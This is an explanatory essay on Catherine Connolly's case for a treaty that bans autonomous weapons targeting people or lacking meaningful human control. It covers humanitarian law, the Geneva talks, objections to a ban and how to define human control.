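# Catherine Connolly on prohibitions, regulations and meaningful human control in autonomous weapons law

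## Connolly's work and the weapons in dispute

Catherine Connolly is an international lawyer who argues that states should negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Once a person has activated these weapons, they select targets and apply force to them in response to sensor data, without further human intervention. She wants the treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that nobody can use with meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. She made the case most fully in *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), an article for the German journal *Ethik und Militär*.

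Connolly (not the Catherine Connolly who is President of Ireland) holds a doctorate in international law and security studies from Dublin City University and a master's degree in war studies from King's College London. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page, she researched and lectured in critical security studies, international relations and international law at Dublin City University's School of Law and Government, and held a postdoctoral fellowship from the Irish Research Council. In 2021 she left academia for Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has campaigned since 2013 for new law on autonomy in weapons. The coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

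Connolly managed Automated Decision Research, the monitoring and research team that Stop Killer Robots created in 2021 and launched in 2022. The team tracks which states support a binding treaty and which weapons, whether fielded or only announced, have features relevant to the debate. It also studies how governments and societies respond to automated decisions outside war. Much of its work was published under the team's name rather than hers, including *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), a short explainer on the campaign's term for machines reducing people to data and acting on them on that basis. She is named as a contributor to *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (2022), a report on British university research by Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues.

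Connolly writes as an advocate, and some of her evidence comes from her own campaign. When she states that most countries in the Geneva talks want binding rules, she cites her team's monitor of state positions. Governments state these positions in public, so anyone can check the team's count.

She appears to have since left Stop Killer Robots, whose staff lists published after August 2025 omit her. *Our team* lists only Sai Bourothu and Gugu Dube under Automated Decision Research, and the newest version of the *About Us* page doesn't include that team.

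### How an autonomous weapon works

Connolly takes her definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva organisation that promotes and watches over the law of war. In the wording that the Red Cross published in 2021, autonomous weapons are those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person starts or launches the weapon. After that the weapon triggers the strike itself, when information from its sensors fits a generalised "target profile", meaning a stored pattern that stands for a kind of target. In order:

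1. A person activates the weapon. This is the last human decision before the strike.
2. Sensors, such as a heat camera or a radar, collect data from the surroundings.
3. Software compares the data with the target profile. Elizabeth Minor, then an adviser at the British weapons-law group Article 36, gave some examples in a podcast that Article 36 recorded in March 2021: a heat shape or radar signature that represents a military vehicle, or, for a person, body shape and perhaps one day biometrics.
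4. If the data match the profile, the weapon applies force. If they do not, it holds fire.

Missile defence already works like this. Minor explained that crews turn a system on for a short time, and it detects and destroys incoming projectiles automatically, without anyone approving each interception.

The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a description of what to strike, and an area and a period in which the weapon will search for things that fit it. The weapon fires when and where it finds a match, so the user does not know in advance which object it will strike, or exactly when or where. A gunner firing an ordinary artillery shell may not see who is standing at the point of impact, but has chosen that point and that moment. The Red Cross says that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", and Connolly quotes another Red Cross remark that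 it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike".

The extent of this ignorance depends on how people use the weapon. Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, described munitions in service that scan a few hectares of ground for a few seconds. A commander who has just studied that ground can be fairly sure what is on it. If the same munition searched a hundred square kilometres for six hours, a convoy might leave and a column of refugees might arrive in that time. The munition would then strike in surroundings that nobody had assessed, even though its sensor and target profile were unchanged.

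Moyes also conceded that the arrangement is militarily useful. If a commander does not know exactly where a target is, a weapon that can find it is worth having. The weapon is partly meant for users with this uncertainty, so engineers are unlikely to remove it. Better sensors will reduce false matches, but the user still will not have chosen the target.

The software can also produce false matches, because it only compares sensor measurements with a simplified model of a tank or a person. A tractor with a hot engine might match the model for an armoured carrier. The models for people are even cruder. Connolly lists weight, heat shape, movement and biometrics as the likely proxies, but a heat shape shows that a person is there, not whether that person is a soldier.

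### Drones, decision-support systems and older weapons

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon in this sense, because its pilot, who may be a continent away, watches a video feed, picks the target and fires. The same aircraft becomes an autonomous weapon if its operator sets it to strike whatever matches a profile. For that reason, the campaign's policy brief, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), treats autonomy as a way of functioning, not a class of hardware, so any weapon counts if its user sets it to work this way.

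Decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a person who then decides, also fall outside the category. They include the AI target recommendation systems that Israel has used in Gaza, which Connolly mentions as a cause for concern. According to Minor, a system is outside the category if someone reviews the computer's suggestion, "no matter how inadequate that might be".

This distinction is clearer on paper than in practice. An officer who approves a hundred suggestions an hour still formally decides each one, but has only about half a minute to do so. The campaign has encountered this difficulty and, according to its annual report, widened its work in 2025 to include decision-support systems and AI-enabled targeting, although it still seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons.

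Read literally, the Red Cross definition also covers many weapons that armed forces already own, because it does not mention AI or require any level of intelligence. Missile defence systems fit it, and arguably so do anti-personnel mines, in which a sensor registers a footstep and sets off the charge. Moyes called these mines an early precursor.

In a 2024 article, Connolly wrote that there were no verified reports of anyone using autonomous weapons that both choose a target and carry out the attack without human approval. But by the definition she had adopted earlier in the article, missile defences were already doing this. Presumably she meant newer weapons that search for targets over a wide area, since she went on to say that numerous states were developing and deploying "precursor systems", and pointed to reports from Ukraine of loitering munitions (which circle over an area before they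 strike) with image recognition. A ban on everything her definition covers would take away ships' defences against missiles, so a treaty built on it would need to regulate some weapons rather than prohibit them.

States have not adopted any legal definition. The campaign wrote in April 2025 that states now broadly agree on what the term means, but its report for the same year said that there is still no agreed definition. Both statements can be true, since diplomats may share a rough understanding of the term and still disagree over legally binding wording. Minor argued that drafting a definition is a task for treaty negotiations, and that the lack of one is no reason to delay them.

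### The rules an attack has to satisfy

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It has no specific rule on autonomous weapons, but its general rules cover attacks with any weapon. Connolly's argument depends on four of these rules.

Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. A pilot may bomb an ammunition depot but not the bakery across the road. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, so whether someone may be attacked can depend on their actions at that moment rather than their clothing.

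Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Bringing down an apartment block full of families to kill one sniper would break this rule.

The rule of precaution in attack requires the people who plan and carry out a strike to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call off the strike when the facts change. If a school bus drives onto a targeted bridge and the attacker can wait for it to cross, the attacker must wait.

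The law also protects people who are *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight") because they are wounded, captured or surrendering. A soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, for example, is no longer a lawful target.

Connolly quotes Red Cross guidance that puts other questions before all of these. A person assessing a target must first ask whether the situation is an armed conflict to which this law applies, and then whether the people concerned are already in the attacker's power, as prisoners are, because nobody may attack such people at any time. She uses the guidance to argue that lawful targeting of people requires a series of judgements about context, and that comparing sensor data with a stored pattern supplies none of them.

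The technology affects the four rules differently. Crude target profiles make it hard to apply distinction and protect people *hors de combat*, since a soldier's weight and body heat do not change when he surrenders. Better recognition software could reduce this problem, and the campaign's brief partly allows for that by limiting its doubts about distinction to "at least in the near future". Proportionality and precaution depend on who else is nearby and what the strike is worth at the moment of impact. According to the brief, machines would lack the judgement for this even if they could tell soldiers from civilians perfectly.

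One reply is that the law places its duties on people, and a commander can sometimes make the proportionality judgement in advance, e.g. for a stretch of empty sea over the next ten minutes. The reply works for small areas and short times, but it gets weaker as either grows.

### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

States have argued over these weapons mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Its restrictions are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon, and the parties can add new ones. In 1995 they added a protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them.

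Talks on autonomous weapons began there in 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts now does the detailed work, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes it as still the predominant forum. Despite its name, the group is a meeting of state delegations. It discusses, drafts and reports but cannot make law, and the states that have joined the convention decide what it may do next.

In November 2023 the CCW's member states gave the group a three-year mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements are building blocks for a text, and "without prejudging its nature" leaves open whether that text would be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force. Connolly called this mandate "weak and without ambition". The group was to report to the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. Foulkes (2026) reported in *U.N. talks seek to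 rein in 'killer robots'* that the United States, Russia and Israel were resisting binding controls as the conference opened.

The CCW takes its decisions by consensus. The chair asks whether any delegation objects to a proposal, and if one does, the proposal fails, so a single state can block a mandate to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. Often that state doesn't even have to object, because delegations that want some outcome will remove whatever it dislikes before the chair asks. In Connolly's account, a small number of highly militarised states have used the rule to water down the group's reports and to stop any advance towards negotiations. Supporters of a protocol need consensus on the group's report, on the mandate to negotiate, and on the protocol itself.

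Connolly writes of "continued abuse" of the CCW's consensus rule. "Abuse" is a campaigner's word for using a power that the rule gives every party, and states with advanced arsenals understandably prefer a forum where they cannot be outvoted. But she is right that the rule favors governments that want no new law, because a single objection is enough to block it. In April 2025 the campaign concluded that the CCW's parties were unlikely ever to agree on a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and it asked states to make the treaty in a forum where no single state could block it.

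## What Connolly would ban and what she would regulate

Connolly wants a treaty with two bans. The first would outlaw autonomous weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control, which roughly means that the user understands the weapon, can foresee its effects, and can limit where, when and how much force it applies. The second would outlaw autonomous weapons that are "designed or used to target people". All other autonomous weapons would stay legal, subject to positive obligations, meaning rules that keep them under human control in practice. This is her version of the two-tier approach, and it matches the policy of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The campaign says a weapon would fail the control test if, for example, the user could not limit the area it operates in or how long it runs, or if its type of target could change during a mission without human approval.

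The two bans overlap, but each covers systems that the other does not. For example, a gun could be set to fire at any human shape in a fenced corridor for ten minutes, by a user who understands how it works, knows who is likely to be there and can switch it off. That gun might meet every requirement for human control, but Connolly would still ban it. In *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, she writes that a system designed or used to target humans should be illegal even if someone can use it with meaningful human control.

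She would ban uncontrollable weapons because users who can't foresee what a weapon will do can't make sure its use is lawful. That reason doesn't apply to the gun in the corridor, so she needs a separate argument for banning weapons that target people.

### The argument against targeting people

Connolly starts by arguing that an autonomous weapon would have to pick out people by crude proxies, such as heat shape or biometrics. Whether someone may lawfully be attacked doesn't depend on any of these. Even face recognition, probably the best of them, could only establish who somebody is, not whether he gave up fighting a minute ago.

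Connolly next considers the chain of legal judgements that must precede any attack on a person, from whether humanitarian law applies at all to whether this person is surrendering. She writes that nobody can trust a machine with them. She gives few examples, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives good ones. In one, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he wants them for himself, but if he is taking them to the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities. The sensor data could be identical in both cases. Surrender is also hard to judge because there is no agreed way to signal it. Some states, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

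Connolly's last argument is about dignity. She says that killing people on the basis of sensor data reduces them to data points, which is wrong in itself. Stop Killer Robots calls this digital dehumanisation. The campaign's 2022 explainer on the term carries her team's name, but a note at the end credits Connolly as the writer. Her examples range from algorithms that set exam grades or refuse loans, through false accusations of welfare fraud and wrongful arrests after face recognition, to weapons as the most extreme case. She accepts that turning information about people into data is not always a problem. She also notes that a machine, unlike a soldier, cannot doubt itself.

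The scale makes the idea easy to understand, but it gives little support to the ban. Most of the milder cases are bad because the algorithm made a mistake. Few people would say that a bank had violated their dignity by correctly approving a loan. To justify banning an accurate weapon on these grounds, Connolly has to show that killing someone because of a data match is wrong even when the match is correct, and she asserts this more than she argues for it. The dignity passage in her 2024 article is short and relies on statements by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross.

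### What better machines would change

Engineers could do more about the complaint about proxies than about the others. A camera that recognises uniforms, rifles and gestures gives better evidence than a heat shape, and software might one day recognise raised hands at night more reliably than a nineteen-year-old conscript. Better training data might also ease some of the worry about bias by reducing face recognition's higher error rates for women and people of colour, which Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) discussed in *Machines not targeting people*, a podcast by Article 36. But even a flawless sensor would not correct the presumption that men of a certain age are combatants, which Moyes pointed out some armed forces already make.

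The point about legal judgement is stronger, because the law places duties on people, however good their equipment. Moyes added that a fighter's status is never fixed, since it changes when he is hurt or lays down his weapon. Because of this uncertainty, a person must make a moral judgement each time. A machine that sorts people into targets and non-targets would replace that judgement with fixed labels. A critic could answer that human judgement is valuable mainly because it prevents wrongful killing, in which case accuracy would still matter.

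Better technology would not weaken the claim about dignity, since even a perfect sensor would only be matching data. But no test could support the claim either, so the performance of these weapons will not persuade a reader who does not share the moral premise.

Moyes acknowledged that existing law does not straightforwardly require a ban on targeting people, and he rests the case for one on morality and precaution. Connolly goes further and calls the use of proxies a legal problem as well as a moral one. Moyes's version is easier to defend because a single lawful use would refute the claim that the law already forbids all such weapons. States can still agree to ban a weapon that has some lawful uses, and the ICRC notes that they have done so before.

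### Four weapons under her rules

Connolly's article does not sort particular weapons into those she would ban and those she would regulate. This section applies her rules to four cases, using explanations from the campaign and Article 36 where her own wording is not specific enough.

Connolly would allow but regulate a ship's system for shooting down incoming missiles. Its targets are missiles, and the crew can watch it and call off an interception. The positive obligations she proposes would probably require little that navies don't already do.

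Connolly might regulate one loitering munition that targets vehicles and ban another with the same airframe and warhead. She would regulate the munition if its user understands what will match the target profile and can limit the area and time in which it operates. She would ban it as uncontrollable if it roams without limits, or if its target profile can change after launch without anyone's approval.

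Connolly's ban would make a sentry gun triggered by human shapes illegal, even beside an empty border fence. South Korea's Super aEgis II has this ability. Sohrabi said in the podcast that its maker, DoDAM, had added a human input before firing because all its customers asked for one. With a person approving each shot, the gun no longer works as an autonomous weapon. But DoDAM designed it to target people unaided, and the ban covers design as well as use. On a strict reading, DoDAM would have to remove the automatic mode rather than leave it switched off, though Connolly doesn't settle this in her article.

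Decision-support systems would fall outside the treaty, and Israel's systems in Gaza show how much that leaves out. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), the Israeli military has used the Gospel to list buildings for attack and Lavender to rate people by their suspected links to armed groups. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", is meant to establish when a target is at a particular place. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* repeats a report by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that Lavender generated at least 37,000 targets in the first six weeks after October 7, 2023. Journalists have also reported that human checks lasted less than a minute, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute. The Israeli military replies that these are tools for managing intelligence.

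Stop Killer Robots agrees that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides separately whether to strike, but still sees digital dehumanisation and a loss of meaningful human control in its use. It is a bit odd that Connolly's treaty would ban the gun at the empty fence but not a system that rated much of a population as potential targets. If the wrong lies in reducing people to data, Lavender does that on a far larger scale. Treating the two differently makes sense only if even a hurried human decision at the end matters morally. Minor conceded that software that suggests targets raises similar problems, and hoped a clear ban on sensor-triggered killing would put pressure on other practices too.

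### People inside vehicles, and weapons put to another use

When a munition matches a tank's radar signature and strikes, the crew die because of a sensor match that nobody reviewed. Connolly doesn't discuss these crews in her article, but Minor said that the ban on targeting people leaves out vehicles and buildings with people inside, and that other parts of the treaty would deal with those. The theologian Erny Gillen takes a similar position in *AI for the Armed Forces Does Not Need a Special Morality* (2024). He would permit autonomous defences that target the means of attack, and accepts that soldiers may become indirect victims.

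The exception has a decent legal basis, since a tank remains a military object whatever its crew is doing, but it is harder to explain morally. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) describes a January 2024 meeting in Stockholm where SIPRI asked experts to judge hypothetical weapons. Most tolerated a munition that would search for enemy tanks for up to two hours in an area without civilians. A few objected to attacks on crewed tanks because they thought it dehumanising for an autonomous weapon to harm people even indirectly. Their objection is consistent with the ban if dignity is the main reason for it.

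If the ban said only "designed" instead of "designed or used", an army could buy a munition sold for use against vehicles and legally load it with a profile of human heat shapes. Adding "or used" would make that illegal while still allowing the munition to be used against vehicles. But a commander might target pick-up trucks because he wants to kill the men who ride in them. As Minor explained the ban, it depends on what the profile represents. The profile in this case still represents a truck, so the attack would fall under the rules on control instead of the ban.

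### How the Red Cross version differs

The ICRC's two tiers look much like Connolly's. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that are designed or used to target people, and it would limit the rest. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. The ICRC would therefore put the pick-up trucks off limits, since they may carry civilians as well as soldiers. Connolly's article contains neither restriction. She asks for limits on time, area and scale, as the ICRC does, but might allow an attack on the trucks if the user had enough control.

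The ICRC also wants a human to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off where feasible, and a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism where it is not. Its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could be broad, because the ICRC names machine learning as a likely source of unpredictability.

The ICRC's case against autonomous weapons that target people relies more on law than Connolly's does. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that using swarms of them that cannot spare the wounded and the surrendering could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also has a precedent in the 1997 ban on mines set off by a person, which did not cover mines set off by a vehicle. That precedent supports Connolly's rule better than her reason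 for it, because states banned anti-personnel mines mainly for their indiscriminate effects, rather than because a pressure plate cannot recognise anyone's humanity.

### The case against the ban

If a machine could tell civilians from fighters better than a frightened soldier can, an army bound by Connolly's treaty would still have to send the soldier, even if more civilians died as a result. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching too fast has seconds to decide and may die if he waits, while a machine can wait because its own survival is not at stake. Modern Diplomacy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) summarises the view of proponents who expect machines to apply distinction and proportionality better than people in the long run, which might make using them a moral duty. Bruun quotes a related warning from the United States that keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians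 could prove "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective", because an accurate weapon with a small warhead may endanger fewer people than the alternative.

Others say the ban rests on a mistake about what the law regulates. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood (2024) disputes that reliability is a simple property of a weapon. Wood (2025) argues that the principle of distinction governs how people use weapons, so lawyers should examine the conditions of each use rather than the technology.

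Bruun's participants also considered a munition that would search for enemy soldiers in trenches for up to twenty minutes, out of radio contact, and split equally over whether anyone should be allowed to use it. Opponents thought the risk of killing wounded or surrendering soldiers was too high. Supporters replied that the user, not the weapon, assesses who may be attacked, and that the law allows some delay between the assessment and the strike, but they still wanted very strict limits on time and area. When Bruun's team changed the targets to civilians taking part in the fighting, identified by the weapons they carried and an "offensive posture", everyone found the scenario unacceptable.

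The most developed objection, the philosopher Maciek Zając's *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), appeared in the same journal issue as Connolly's article. Zając puts the burden of proving compliance with the law of war on those who would permit autonomous weapons. They must show that each design passes realistic tests, and he suspects that many designs, especially those built with machine learning, will fail. He also argues that a single counterexample refutes the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply, and he offers an unmanned fighter that attacks enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Aircrews in long-range jet combat can surrender only by bailing out, so everyone aboard an enemy aircraft there is a lawful target.

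For all other objections, Zając puts the burden of proof on those who want a ban. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and a ban would require Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a weapon that might help them survive. The reasons for a ban must therefore be as widely accepted as the right to self-defence, and people must be willing to apply them to other weapons too. He thinks the objection from dignity fails this test. Enemy fighters are lawful targets, and an attacker who obeys the law of war already shows them as much respect as fighting them allows. Any further mercy would endanger the people they might go on to kill.

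Zając uses the example of an autonomous fighter aircraft to argue against a ban on all autonomous weapons. This doesn't count against Connolly's position, because the aircraft's targets are other aircraft and she would only regulate it. His argument about dignity is a serious objection, however, because she would ban autonomous weapons that target people even if they complied with the law.

Connolly does not appear to have answered Zając in print. In her article she dismisses the military benefits of autonomous weapons as "potential and unproven", and Zając calls their value somewhat speculative, though he expects it to be large. On dignity, the nearest thing to a reply is a statement at the UN in New York, in which Stop Killer Robots (2025) said that no algorithm can recognise a human being as human or grasp what it means to end a life, and that the harm falls on civilian and military victims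 alike. An artillery shell can't do these things either. The campaign could respond that a person chose where the shell would land, but the gunner often doesn't know who is there, so the difference is smaller than the campaign suggests.

Article 36 has a better reply to the demand for proof. Moyes argued that states would lose little by giving up weapons that target people in this way, because few armed forces had adopted them and nobody had invested heavily in them. Minor answered the suggestion that armies could use them where there are no civilians. She said that wounded soldiers would still be there, and that declaring such zones shifts the burden onto civilians to get out of the way. None of the three, including Connolly, directly addresses the case of a machine that makes fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do.

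### Evidence from the battlefield

States may have more to lose by giving up these weapons now than when Moyes spoke in 2021. In a 2022 explainer, Connolly pointed to two loitering munitions already in use. A UN panel had reported that forces in Libya used the Turkish Kargu-2, which was programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. In Ukraine, Russia had reportedly used the KUB-BLA, which is said to recognise targets by image. Neither report established that a machine had selected and killed a person by itself. In 2024 Connolly wrote that there were still no verified reports of autonomous weapons attacking without human approval.

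In June 2026 *New Scientist* reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in Ukraine at about the time Connolly was writing. Tom's Hardware's account of the story, *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, cites the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front line in a fully autonomous "Terminator Mode". Human pilots later flew other drones over the area, and the Ukrainians concluded that the quadcopters had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says the drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered and describes the mission as a one-off.

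If the account is accurate, Connolly's treaty would have outlawed the mission, because the drones were set to attack people along with everything else. The account doesn't quite disprove her remark about verified reports, because its only source is a man who makes drones, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and the deaths were inferred from what the piloted drones found afterwards. Both *Small Wars Journal* articles qualify it with an "if".

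Broader claims about use in war are harder to assess. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, describes heavy use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza, Yemen, Iran and Sudan. The ICRC says that armed forces typically use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. The two accounts may differ partly because they define autonomous weapons differently. The difference matters for the ban on targeting people, because the ICRC defends that ban as a continuation of present practice and says it would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed autonomous weapons that target people. If Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth, Ukraine had already built and used such a weapon by the middle of 2024.

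## How she defines meaningful human control

Connolly's ban on uncontrollable weapons is only as clear as the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, she asks for specific rules that define it, because control could otherwise become a "box-ticking" exercise. For example, an army could have an officer press a key whenever a red square appears on a screen, and report that a human controls every strike.

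A sentence in the Group of Governmental Experts' July 2024 draft addressed this by also counting weapons as autonomous if they needed "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 (2024) supported the sentence as a guard against loopholes. It might have covered some of the rubber-stamped systems that Minor had placed outside the category in 2021, but it was no longer in the draft by December 2025.

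### What the user must know and limit

Connolly wants a weapon to be predictable, which she thinks depends partly on its user. A system is predictable only if the user can adequately understand both the system and the context of use. For example, a crew can predict what a munition that attacks anything with a hot engine will do if they know how it selects targets and have checked that nobody is farming in the valley, but not if they believe it recognises tanks. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) separates predictability from reliability, meaning how consistently a weapon performs. The munition could be perfectly reliable and still surprise its users. Connolly doesn't list reliability separately, but Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) includes both.

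Distinction requires a commander to aim only at military objects, which the commander can't do without knowing what else will match the target profile. Proportionality requires an estimate of civilian harm, and the commander can only guess at that harm if the weapon might do something unexpected.

The user must also understand how the weapon works and what an attack would probably do in that particular place. The campaign asks for a "sufficient functional understanding", which might mean knowing that the sensor confuses a tractor and trailer with a missile launcher, but doesn't mean reading the code. Knowing about that flaw is of little use unless the commander also knows that the harvest has started and tractors are likely to be in the area.

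Connolly's remaining requirements are limits on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. She relies on the Red Cross, which argues that such limits let users be "reasonably certain upon launching the attack" that it will be lawful. The limits also leave less time for circumstances to change and make supervision easier. Scale matters most for proportionality, since one strike on a vehicle near a village might be justified when twelve would not be.

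The same requirements make it harder for a commander to avoid blame after an attack. Human Rights Watch argues that it would be legally difficult, and possibly unjust, to hold a person liable for what a system did beyond human control. A commander who understood the weapon and set its limits can't easily claim to have been surprised by what it did. The campaign adds that the user should be able to explain an attack's effects afterwards, which in practice probably means the weapon must record what its sensors detected and why it fired. Connolly's article doesn't include this requirement. This is a gap, because without records investigators would have to rely on the commander's account of what went wrong.

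### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A munition searches for enemy armoured vehicles in countryside with 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. For each civilian vehicle, there is a 1% chance that the munition will wrongly match it to the target profile. The expected number of wrongful matches is the area times the density times the error rate:

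- Searching 10 square kilometres: 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05
- Searching 1,000 square kilometres: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful match is about 5% in the small area and over 99% in the large one. The munition is the same in both cases, so a commander could not determine from a test of the hardware alone whether the attack would be lawful.

Limiting the scale of force reduces the risk to civilians, but the risk remains high when the search area is large. Suppose the munition has a single warhead and the area contains one enemy vehicle, which the munition is certain to recognise. It comes across vehicles in random order and strikes the first match. The chance that it hits a civilian vehicle instead of the enemy is about 2.5% in the small area and about 80% in the large one.

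Even in the small area, a longer search increases the expected number of wrongful matches. If five more civilian vehicles drive in every hour, a munition that searches for six hours will examine 35 vehicles instead of five, and the expected number rises to 0.35. If dusk or rain then triples the error rate for all of them, it rises to 1.05, which is 21 times the figure the commander relied on when deciding to launch.

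The arithmetic doesn't account for how many people are in each vehicle, and one might be a bus with forty passengers. The errors might not be independent, since the sensor could misidentify a common model of lorry every time. The 1% has to be estimated from tests, and results from a dry range may be a poor guide to performance in a muddy village. Attacking a correctly matched target can also be unlawful, e.g. if the tank is parked against the wall of a full hospital. Humanitarian law doesn't set an acceptable number of wrongful matches, so a commander would have to weigh even 0.05 against the value of the target and the harm that other available weapons would do.

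### From an open phrase to a legal line

The term "meaningful human control" came from Article 36. Moyes took part in a May 2014 meeting about it that fed into *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In *Meaningful Human Control*, Roff and Moyes explained that "meaningful" mainly signalled that governments and others still had to define the concept together. They left open what control requires and how far away, in distance or time, a person can be and still have it.

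This openness helped the phrase to spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) wrote that it expressed a point of "overwhelming consensus". But Connolly uses it to separate the weapons she would ban from those she would regulate, and a phrase that many governments can endorse because each may interpret it differently is a poor basis for a prohibition. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer notes that one might call banning autonomous weapons and requiring control two sides of the same coin, but treats them as different approaches to the problem.

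The difference matters when a weapon can be controlled in some places but not others. The munition in the example might be acceptable over ten square kilometres of desert but uncontrollable over a city. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit systems if their "technical configuration or environment of use" prevents the user from meeting its requirements. It isn't clear whether this would prohibit the munition itself or only its use over the city. Human Rights Watch's version is easier to apply. It would ban weapons that lack control "by their nature", such as complex systems whose machine learning produces unpredictable or inexplicable effects, and deal with everything else through positive obligations. Connolly's wording, "cannot be used with meaningful human control", fits Human Rights Watch's version better, since the munition can be used with such control in some places.

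The drawback of this reading is that the munition stays in the arsenal. Human Rights Watch (2025) warned the expert group about this in a statement. Supporters of cluster munitions had often said armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but states that owned them then used them repeatedly in cities and towns.

### Other ways to divide up control

Human Rights Watch's 2020 report sorts the components of control, none of which is enough on its own, into three groups. Decision-making components are what a person needs to judge an attack, including enough time to deliberate. Technological components are features of the weapon, such as reliability and ways for the operator to receive information and intervene after activation. Operational components limit when and where the weapon works and what it can target.

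Much of this matches Connolly's list, but she does not separately require time to deliberate or the ability to intervene. The omission matters most for fast weapons, because a user might understand a missile defence system thoroughly and confine it to a small area, but have only two seconds to stop a mistake. Human Rights Watch made the same point in 2025, saying that the value of a kill switch depends on how long the operator has to use it.

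Human Rights Watch would also limit the delay between a person's legal assessment and the use of force. Connolly's limit on duration only partly restricts this delay, because a munition that searches for only ten minutes could still strike based on an assessment made the day before.

The Red Cross and SIPRI treat the measures as partial substitutes. Connolly quotes their view that the right mix varies with the context, and that if one type is inadequate or hard to apply, others "may rise in prominence". For example, if jamming will cut the radio link, nobody can supervise the munition, so the commander might compensate by limiting it to a smaller area and a shorter search. In their joint work (SIPRI 2020), the two organisations describe the underlying worry as distance "in time, space and understanding" between a decision to use force and its consequences.

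### Is it too vague?

An obvious complaint about Connolly's definition is that it depends largely on words like "adequate" and "sufficient". She doesn't give a maximum area, a maximum duration or an acceptable error rate. One answer comes from Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control*, which Automated Decision Research published in 2023. Connolly's team compared what states had said about human control of autonomous weapons. They found that states used different adjectives, including "meaningful", "sufficient" and "appropriate", but agreed on much of what control requires, particularly in three areas that could give rules their technical basis.

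An earlier review, Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), similarly found that states named many of the same elements, including explainability, predictability, reliability and limits on time and place. Both findings are plausible, but they come from organisations that want a treaty, and comparing public positions can't show how much a government would accept in binding language.

A better defence is that the law of war already depends on terms like these. Nobody has put a number on "excessive" civilian harm, but commanders still have to apply the rule, so a vague standard can be a real legal duty. This defends the positive obligations better than the ban, however. Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and enforce, and inspectors can recognise an anti-personnel mine without asking who plans to use it or where. They could not do that with a weapon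 whose legality depends on its user's understanding. Connolly could reduce the problem by banning a few features outright, such as target profiles that change during a mission without human approval, and leaving the variable limits to regulation.

The operator may also stop paying attention or trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, cites research linking boredom and low engagement to mind-wandering and withdrawn effort. A person who has watched a system make 200 correct identifications is unlikely to examine the next one closely. Understanding the system helps, since it includes knowing where the system fails, but it doesn't keep the operator alert.

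Devitt proposes that people exercise control in advance, through directives that set out what a weapon may do. This avoids relying on a tired operator, but Human Rights Watch wants control at the time of the attack, "not long before", because the civilian harm and the military advantage may change in the meantime. Connolly's limits are a reasonable compromise because the commander judges the attack before launch, when there is time to think, and the weapon has to finish before that judgement is out of date.

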